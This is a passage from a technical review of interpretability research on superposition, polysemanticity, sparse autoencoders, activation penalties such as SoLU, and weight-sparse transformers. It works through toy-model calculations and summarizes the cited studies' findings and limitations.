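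The ReLU makes this possible. Suppose feature i is present at full strength, all other features are absent, and b is zero. The loss then includes Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² if the network stores feature i too weakly, plus Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² for each false reading on another feature j. Without the ReLU, negative false readings would add as much to the loss as positive ones, and storing more features than dimensions would never reduce the loss. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, both false readings were negative, so the ReLU removes them. A negative b can also remove small positive false readings, although it weakens the true ones too.

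Some combinations still cannot be recovered. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when all three of those features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are present. No method of reading h could tell the two cases apart.

### When sharing a dimension pays

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two equally important, independent features and one dimension. Let each feature be present with probability p and, when present, take a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each feature then has a mean of p/2 and an average square of p/3.

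One option is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the mean for the second. The expected loss is the variance of the second feature:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and to read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), with no bias. Both readings are correct if at most one feature is present. If both are present, the network reads the larger one as the difference between them and the smaller one as zero, so each reading is off by the smaller value. The smaller of two such random values has an average square of 1/6. There are two errors of this size, and they occur with probability p², so the expected loss is

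2 × 1/6 × p² = p²/3

Sharing wins when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Probability that a feature is present | Loss if both share | Loss if one is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

The advantage of sharing a dimension grows quickly as features become rarer, because a dropped feature causes errors whenever it occurs, while features that share a dimension cause errors only when they occur together. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss.

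The threshold depends on the setup. The shared code above is not fully tuned. Making both weights slightly larger would raise the threshold to about 0.58, and adding a bias would raise it further. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1, and find that sharing is better below 1/2. Their comparison assumes that the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it output the mean instead, the threshold would be 1/3.

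The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I ≤ 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature one-tenth as important as its partner is therefore worth storing only if p is below 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these choices in a phase diagram, a chart of which solution results under which conditions. They trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that a feature was present from 1 to 0.01. Each network either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or used the dimension for it alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, as the calculation predicts, because the best solution changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

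Scarce dimensions can also lead a network to merge common features so thoroughly that nobody can separate them again, which is worse than superposition, where rare features stay mostly recoverable. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for the version of the model without a bias, in which two common and important features can end up pointing in the same direction. If the two features are equally important, the network outputs the average of their values for both. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and always outputting its mean. A network without a bias cannot output that mean for a dropped feature, so it does better by blending the features than by dropping one.

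Recovering the features can still require a nonlinear readout. In the version with features of 0 or 1, the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains nearly all of it when the features are rare. An auditor who used only a linear probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the network had barely stored the feature.

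### Dimensions as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, or one whole dimension. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, each of three features evenly spaced in a plane has 2/3, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

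Training lowers the loss most when each bit of capacity goes to the feature for which it reduces the loss most. At the best allocation, adding a little capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ. A feature gets a dimension to itself if adding capacity would still reduce the loss at a rate above λ when the feature already has a full dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss at a rate below λ.

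If each additional unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the one before, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features, which then share dimensions. If each additional unit helps more, no features share, because every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loss is

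(k − 1) Σ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The number k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A high k makes it more important to represent each feature at the right strength and relatively less important to avoid interference. A feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ is above λ and nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1). For a normal distribution k is 3, so the two limits coincide and no features share. For a feature that is zero 90 percent of the time and otherwise normally distributed, k is 30, and all features with an importance between about 7 and 100 percent of λ share dimensions.

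This account predicts that a model's most important features are the easiest to isolate. But importance here means how much a feature affects the training loss, which may be very different from how much it matters to an auditor. A feature involved in a rare but dangerous behavior could have little effect on the average loss, in which case it would share dimensions with other features or not be represented at all.

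The network's design also affects how many features mix. In the ReLU model, features often form small groups, such as pairs and triangles, and interfere only within their group. In the model with quadratic activations, they form one large group, so a feature can interfere with many others. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the choice of architecture could therefore be a way to control mixing even when the number of dimensions is fixed.

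### Rare features and quiet units

Sparsity in the data encourages superposition in these models. Each feature is absent from most inputs, as a feature for legal citations is absent from most text. This differs from activation sparsity, which means that few of the model's units are active on any one input.

The rarity of features and a penalty on hidden-unit activity can have opposite effects on whether features share a unit. In the example with one dimension, a hidden unit that stores a single feature is active with probability p. If it stores two features in opposite directions, it is active whenever either is present, with probability 2p − p². For p = 0.1, sharing raises the unit's activity from 10 to 19 percent of inputs. Penalizing activity would therefore add a penalty for sharing that the toy model's loss lacks, without changing how rare the features are in the data.

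The toy model also provides little evidence about individual neurons. It applies no nonlinear function to h, so h resembles the residual stream more than the neurons of an MLP. The results therefore concern overlap between feature directions, not the mixing of features in neurons that can occur even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

### Storing features and computing with them

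A network can store a huge number of features in few dimensions if only a few are present at once, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a language model also has to compute new features from the stored ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this requires a much larger network. For a broad class of problems, such as working out which pairs of features are present together, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Doubling the neurons multiplies this limit by slightly less than four, whereas adding a fixed number of dimensions can double the number of features a network can store.

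The limit still allows far more features than neurons. Adler and Shavit also interpret it as a limit on how far anyone can compress a model without losing abilities. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers designs that must be able to perform any task in a large family. A network built for one task may need fewer neurons.

### Do larger models mix less?

Superposition can persist even when a larger compute budget allows a model to have more dimensions. In the toy model, the network first uses the extra dimensions to represent features it had been leaving out. When features far outnumbered dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

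Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied this process further in *Emergent phases of superposition*, using 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks stored some of the features and ignored the rest, but they always stored more features than they had dimensions. As the networks became wider, the number of features per dimension rose, then peaked at around the width where the network could store every feature. Beyond that width, adding dimensions mainly reduced interference, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. This critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present, so data with more features present at once require a wider network.

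Even beyond the critical width, interference decreases slowly as width grows. For 10,000 stored features of equal strength, the smallest possible average squared overlap between two directions is about 0.0009 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.0004 in 2,000, where the network would still hold five features per dimension. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width is larger when some features are much rarer than others, as words and topics in language are.

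Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for the same pattern in four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the token vectors in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that their toy model predicts when all features are stored with overlap.

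Wider models therefore seem to have less interference between any two token vectors, but they remain in superposition because they represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The measurements cover only one matrix and do not test whether people find wider models easier to understand. A matching exponent also does not prove that interference causes the improvement in loss, as Shi and colleagues note. Depth may also contribute to that improvement. Liu and colleagues observe that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have grown mostly by adding layers, which would do little to relieve a shortage of dimensions.

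Their toy experiments also suggest that performance and interpretability can conflict. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. Liu and colleagues therefore propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. This might save computation but make the features harder to separate.

Features can overlap for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together from features that share them because they are related. For example, a model may arrange the days of the week in a circle because their order matters. Adding dimensions would not necessarily remove this overlap, and an auditor who treated it as interference would lose information. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still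 a hypothesis about large language models.

A more direct test is to add neurons without adding parameters. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained small networks to decide whether all four inputs in any of eight groups were on. They split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. The original network with eight neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy. After the split and more training, accuracy was 88.7 percent if inputs were divided randomly and 99.4 percent if each group's inputs were kept together. Features overlapped less after the split, and the benefit was generally largest when there were many groups per neuron.

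These results support the idea that having too few neurons, not just too few parameters, causes interference. But splitting also gave each neuron fewer connections, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of width. Kong and colleagues found similar accuracy gains on image classification but did not test transformers.

A shortage of dimensions should affect very small models most. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers, especially those with under 1.5 million parameters. The researchers inserted SoLU, a function that suppresses weak interference by strengthening large activations relative to small ones. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 percent in networks built from blocks of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two designs for phones, but by only about 1 percent in networks built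 from ConvNeXt blocks. The researchers conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference and that this makes them scale poorly at very small sizes.

The size of the drop is only indirect evidence, since SoLU could also harm a network for other reasons. In MobileNetV3, the features pointed in mostly separate directions before the change and became more aligned after it, which fits poorly with the claim that the original network relied on overlap. The study did not have people interpret any features, but it shows that networks under similar size limits can respond very differently to the same change, so a network's design matters as well as its size.

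Human tests of larger vision models have given mixed results. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) considered whether larger models would have room for more units with a single meaning. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. They chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine models, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. In a further test of two models, accuracy fell sharply when the new images were slightly less extreme, so even the high scores reflected a limited understanding of what the units did.

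That test turned out to be a poor way to compare models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it after replacing the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32 because they could still rule out wrong answers. Measured against these baselines, ViT-B/32 was more interpretable than ResNet-50, which reversed the original order. The lack of improvement that Zimmermann and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale.

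Colin and colleagues compared models using SAE latents instead of neurons. Participants studied examples of a latent and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. The median score was 80.3 for a model with 384 dimensions and 86 for a similar model with 768, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Participants' written descriptions of latents also agreed slightly more for the wider model. Because an SAE separates overlapping features before participants see them, these scores do not show whether the wider model's neurons were less mixed. Something besides width also affected the scores, since four newer models with the same 768 dimensions but different training scored between 71 and 79.7, all below the narrower model.

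## Do penalties on activity make single neurons easier to read?

Without a penalty on activity, training does not directly push a model to give each feature its own neuron, even if the model has enough neurons for all its features. The penalty adds some pressure to do so, because spreading a feature over several neurons raises their total activity.

The penalty does much less to stop several features from sharing a neuron. Sharing even saves a little activity compared with giving two features separate neurons, because the shared neuron counts only once when both features are present.

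### Three ways to reduce activity

An L1 penalty is an auxiliary loss that adds up the absolute values of a layer's activations:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training could set each activation freely, and moving it from a positive value a to z added (a − z)² to the prediction error. The sum of the error and the penalty would be lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak activations but also shrinks strong ones.

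A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't shrink the ones it keeps, but it allows the same number for every token, even though some tokens may involve many more features than others.

SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, makes neurons compete:

SoLU(a)ᵢ = aᵢ exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Each neuron's value is multiplied by a fraction that is larger for stronger neurons. The fractions add up to 1, so a strong neuron suppresses the others. The three methods have different effects on the same four activations:

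| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k rule, k = 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SoLU | 1.99 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

SoLU leaves small values where the other two methods leave zeros, and these small values turned out to matter.

### SoLU and layer normalization

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that the SoLU activation function would make models easier to interpret by discouraging them from spreading features over many neurons. SoLU shrinks spread-out activations more than concentrated ones. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into roughly (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is only about a third as long. SoLU also made training very slightly slower.

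SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU recovered the lost performance. This standard operation subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting models, which had up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, matched the performance of ordinary models of the same size to within 5 percent.

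Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each of several models without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without. That difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so competition between neurons may account for only part of the gain.

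Layer normalization also undid some of the suppression. It turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so a pattern that SoLU has made faint returns to full strength. The denominator in SoLU has no effect on what the model computes, because it divides all activations by the same number and normalization cancels that division. The denominator changes only the activations before normalization, which are the ones the raters saw.

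One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words after normalization than before it. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the result fits the idea that the model had moved some features into weak activations, where they were arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features, especially in the first layer.

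They later lost confidence in their test, because a neuron that is easy to interpret when strongly active may still respond to a mix of features when weakly active. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which could improve the score by moving the mixing to weaker activations. Barez and colleagues suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse.

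### Sparse coding inside a language model

CRATE, a language model that Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, compared with GPT-2, uses an L1-style penalty in the design of each layer. It replaces the MLP with two steps of a sparse-coding algorithm:

A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ)

A₂ = ReLU(A₁ − ηDᵀ(DA₁ − Z) − ηλ)

Z is the layer's input, D is a learned dictionary of patterns, and η is the step size. The first step activates a neuron only if the match between its pattern and the input exceeds λ. The second step corrects the activations for the reconstruction error, DA₁ − Z, and subtracts the threshold again. The layer's output is DA₂.

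Bai and Ma scored neurons by having a language model predict their activations from automatically generated descriptions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, apparently multiplied by 100. One test used random passages, and another added passages that strongly activated the neuron.

| Layers | CRATE, random | GPT-2, random | CRATE, combined | GPT-2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
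| 1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 8.05 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 9.1 | 3.57 |
| 6 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 7.96 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 6.34 |

The 103 percent gain that the paper emphasizes comes from the random passages at six layers. But GPT-2 did better at one layer, and the gap at 12 layers was small on the combined test. All the scores were low, so the descriptions predicted little of what an average neuron did in either model.

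CRATE was also worse at predicting text. An earlier, less accurate checkpoint had lower interpretability scores, so weaker performance alone does not seem to explain why CRATE's neurons were more interpretable. The 12-layer CRATE also scored higher than a GPT-2 model with almost the same number of parameters, so a smaller parameter count does not explain the gain either. However, CRATE has a different attention module, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparse activity.

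Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on both models. On a third test, using short passages, SAE latents scored 34.8 points higher than CRATE's own neurons and 38.1 points higher than GPT-2's. By this measure, an SAE helped almost as much on CRATE, which has sparse coding built in, as on GPT-2. On the combined test, however, the SAE lowered CRATE's score by 10.2 points, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test.

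### How chance puts two features in one neuron

An L1 penalty can leave features mixed within single neurons even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 paper by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, traces some of this mixing to random initialization and calls it incidental polysemanticity. Their post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the model they studied, a small autoencoder similar to the toy model of superposition but with an L1 penalty on its hidden activations. The autoencoder has at least as many hidden neurons as features, and only one feature is present at a time.

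The penalty makes neurons compete for each feature. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights from one feature to the hidden neurons, and let s be the sum of their squares. Ignoring false readings on other features, the loss when this feature is present at full strength is

(1 − s)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes a positive weight w at the rate

4(1 − s)w − λ

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, and the second subtracts the same amount from all of them. A weight shrinks if it is below λ/(4(1 − s)). For λ = 0.04, this threshold is 0.02 when s is 0.5, and rises to 0.1 when s reaches 0.9. As the feature's representation gets stronger, the smaller weights therefore fall to 0 until only one is left. Lecomte reports that every weight in the experiments ended at 0 or close to ±1.

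Each feature is usually represented by the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for it, and the same neuron can represent two features. With n features and m neurons, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of such pairs is n(n − 1)/(2m). In about half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign, so each feature causes a large false reading of the other, and training separates them. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so the false reading is negative and the ReLU on the output removes it. Sharing the neuron then adds nothing to the loss, so about n²/(4m) pairs should remain.

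For 1,000 features, this formula predicts about 250 shared pairs with 1,000 neurons and 25 with 10,000. The expected number falls to one at about 250,000 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of hidden neurons and found about as many polysemantic neurons as they expected from chance.

This simple model ignores the fact that real features sometimes occur together, which would cause errors when they share a neuron. The surviving pairs also have opposite signs, so researchers who interpret positive and negative activations separately would see one feature in each. But Shi and colleagues note that incidental polysemanticity also appears in trained models, and that noise, like sparsity penalties, can preserve it. This is another reason not to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition.

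### Why sparse autoencoders merge features

SAEs face a similar problem, even though researchers use them to separate features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes an SAE by three quantities. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity is the average, over all latents, of 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the latent's direction and that of the closest true concept. A latent that matches one concept scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

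Most SAEs are trained to keep only the rate and distortion low. Mixing concepts can reduce both at once, because one latent for two concepts reconstructs both of them but counts as a single active unit. Consider an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, and three concepts. Thunder and lightning appear together in 20 percent of passages and each appears alone in 5 percent. Football appears only by itself. If each missing or falsely added concept counts as an error of 1, the average errors are as follows:

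| What the two latents represent | Football in 20% of passages | Football in 2% of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning; football | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Thunder; lightning | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Thunder and lightning together; football | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Thunder and lightning together; lightning alone | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The best SAE merges thunder and lightning into one latent when football is common. When football is rare, it uses one latent for the pair and another for lightning alone, so an auditor who looked only at the lightning latent would miss most of the passages about lightning. If both latents could be active at once, separate latents for thunder and lightning would be best when football is rare, with an error of only 0.02. Merging would still be best when football is common, because there are too few latents for all three concepts.

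Mencattini and colleagues show that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, which differs from correlation because two common concepts can often occur together without being correlated. Merging is almost the reverse of superposition, where features share dimensions most easily if they rarely occur together. A limit on dimensions and a limit on active units can therefore mix different pairs of features.

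The exact results assume that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and that each latent is a simple sum of concepts. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, allowing one to eight active latents. When they added a penalty on polysemanticity, the latents became cleaner, but errors grew or more latents were active. They conclude that making latents cleaner without either drawback requires changing the training data.

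In real models nobody knows the true concepts, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these on SAEs for Google's Gemma. They reasoned that an SAE with fewer active latents and a smaller error should be more polysemantic than one with more active latents and a larger error. The measure based on automated descriptions by language models ranked 89 percent of such pairs of top-k SAEs in the opposite order, while random guessing would get 50 percent wrong. Sparse probing did best, but still got 35 percent wrong. The evidence against the measures is limited because the theory concerns the best possible SAE under each set of limits, and SAEs that fall short of the best could break the predicted order even if the measure were perfect.

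### A layer designed for speed

The L1 penalty and SoLU save little computation by themselves, because the model has to compute an activation before it knows whether the activation is small. The design that Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, proposes in place of the MLP avoids this by choosing neurons in advance. A small gating network scores the neurons, keeps the eight with the highest scores in each of the layer's parallel channels, and skips the rest. For one channel, the output is

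y = Σ gᵢ (uᵢ·x) vᵢ

where gᵢ is the score of a selected neuron, uᵢ is the direction it reads from the input x, and vᵢ is the direction it writes to the output. To choose among a million neurons, the gating network needs only two lists of 1,000 scores, because each neuron corresponds to one entry from each list. In Schug's largest models, fewer than 0.1 percent of the parameters in these layers are active on any token.

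These models predicted text better than models with ordinary MLPs that used the same amount of computation. They would not necessarily run faster on current chips, which are built for dense calculations. Unusually, the selected neurons are linear, and adding a nonlinear function to each made predictions worse. Choosing the neurons is the layer's only nonlinear step, so an auditor who knows which neurons are active and their scores can treat the rest of the layer as a simple matrix.

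Schug tested interpretability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, using the scores of the selected neurons to represent the computation at each token. Tokens with similar scores often had related uses. The scores for one character's name resembled those for other names, and the closest matches for "dog" included other animals. But the closest matches for "wore" were not very close and had no clear connection to it.

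Another experiment tested whether the choice of neurons affects what the model recalls. Schug gave the model prompts such as "The turtle was", which was often followed by "slow" in the training stories, and replaced the neuron scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction partway toward the other noun's adjective. The effect was larger when Schug replaced the scores at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it reads the noun.

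The experiments show that combinations of neurons carry meaning, but do not test whether each neuron has a single meaning. They also do not compare this model with a dense one, so they cannot show whether choosing so few neurons made the computation easier to understand.

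## Does training with few connections produce smaller circuits?

Training a model with most of its weights at zero is a more direct way to get small circuits than limiting how many neurons are active, because it leaves each neuron with only a few connections to follow. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream, so an auditor may have to check thousands of weights to learn why one became active. Limiting how many neurons are active does not reduce the number of connections each one has.

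In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small, sparsely connected language models on Python code at OpenAI. They wanted to discourage the models from spreading one concept over many neurons and to leave few enough connections for a person to read.

### Keeping only the largest weights

In each training step, the optimizer first updates all the weights in the usual way. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights out of four, for example, (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another.

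Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Because the training method sets the number of nonzero weights, Gao and colleagues could make a model wider without giving it more connections.

The models also had a mild limit on activations, which left about a quarter of them nonzero at many points in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The results therefore come from sparse weights combined with a looser limit on activations.

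### Finding and counting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string to predict whether `.add` or `+=` comes next.

They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They divided the model into nodes, such as a single neuron or a single dimension that a layer reads from the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node received a mask, an adjustable number that keeps the node if it is positive and mean-ablates it otherwise. The search left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the masks, to minimize

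task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search favors small circuits. An on/off switch gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a tiny change in the mask usually changes nothing, so the search used the slope of a smooth curve instead. It ended with the smallest circuit it could find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

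This common limit lets us compare circuits at matched fidelity. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily replace them.

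Counting edges favors sparse models to some extent. If ten neurons read from ten dimensions in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes might have 20. Fewer edges make it easier to trace how the neurons interact, but a 16-fold reduction in edges does not mean an auditor has 16 times fewer neurons to understand.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps. In the first step, two neurons in the earliest MLP read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it is.

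The second step uses an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. How well they match determines how much of the earlier token's value the head copies. In this circuit, the neuron that detects quotation marks supplies the key, and the neuron that records their type supplies the value. The query is always positive, so the head copies mostly from the opening quotation mark. The copied value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

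The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the attention channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter for other inputs, so the explanation covers how the model closes strings in this task but not everything these parts do. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on ordinary training data and found that some, but not all, had a single meaning there too.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, which determines whether the model should close it with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the number of tokens grows, from 0.1 for two open brackets in 20 tokens to 0.01 for two in 200, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The complete model and dense models of similar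 ability did fail on them.

That prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's size because it concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit. But the string and bracket circuits are favorable cases. Gao and colleagues studied three tasks in detail, chose them because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt anyone could trace them without knowing the task in advance.

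### What sparse weights cost

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. Longer training improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Barez and colleagues still described such scaling as a challenge in November 2026. The existing circuits contain nodes that have several functions, especially on harder tasks. Circuits for complex behavior in a more capable model could be far too large to read by hand.

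Gao and colleagues also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips work best on solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Because the zeros in a sparse model are scattered, it is usually faster to multiply by them than to skip them.

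Some chips can skip zeros when every group of four weights contains at least two, but this at most doubles the speed. During training, the program must compute updates even for weights at zero, to find out which should become nonzero again. Many neurons also stop activating, which wastes part of the model. Better software could narrow the efficiency gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues expect dense models to remain more efficient even on chips designed for sparse ones, because moving weights individually takes extra wiring.

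The restriction on connections therefore increases the compute the model needs. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" but says the team accepted it because zero weights guarantee that most nodes do not interact directly, so an auditor doesn't have to account for weak, accidental connections between them.

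### Are zero weights necessary?

Limiting only the number of active neurons can also produce circuits with few neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. The model kept only the eight strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each layer and had no limit on nonzero weights. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95 percent of the probability the model gave its predicted token. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

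The sparse model's neurons were also easier to describe. Automated descriptions were 87 percent accurate at predicting which passages activated a neuron, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 67 percent for a dense model of the same width. But Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from the dense models, so their experiment does not measure how much smaller the sparse model's circuits were. They also counted neurons rather than connections, and each neuron could still have hundreds of connections.

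Ordinary models may be easier to trace than researchers once assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. If so, an auditor could trace some circuits in existing models through their neurons, without sparse training. The size of sparse training's advantage therefore matters, and it depends on whether the extracted circuits reflect what the model actually does.

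### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

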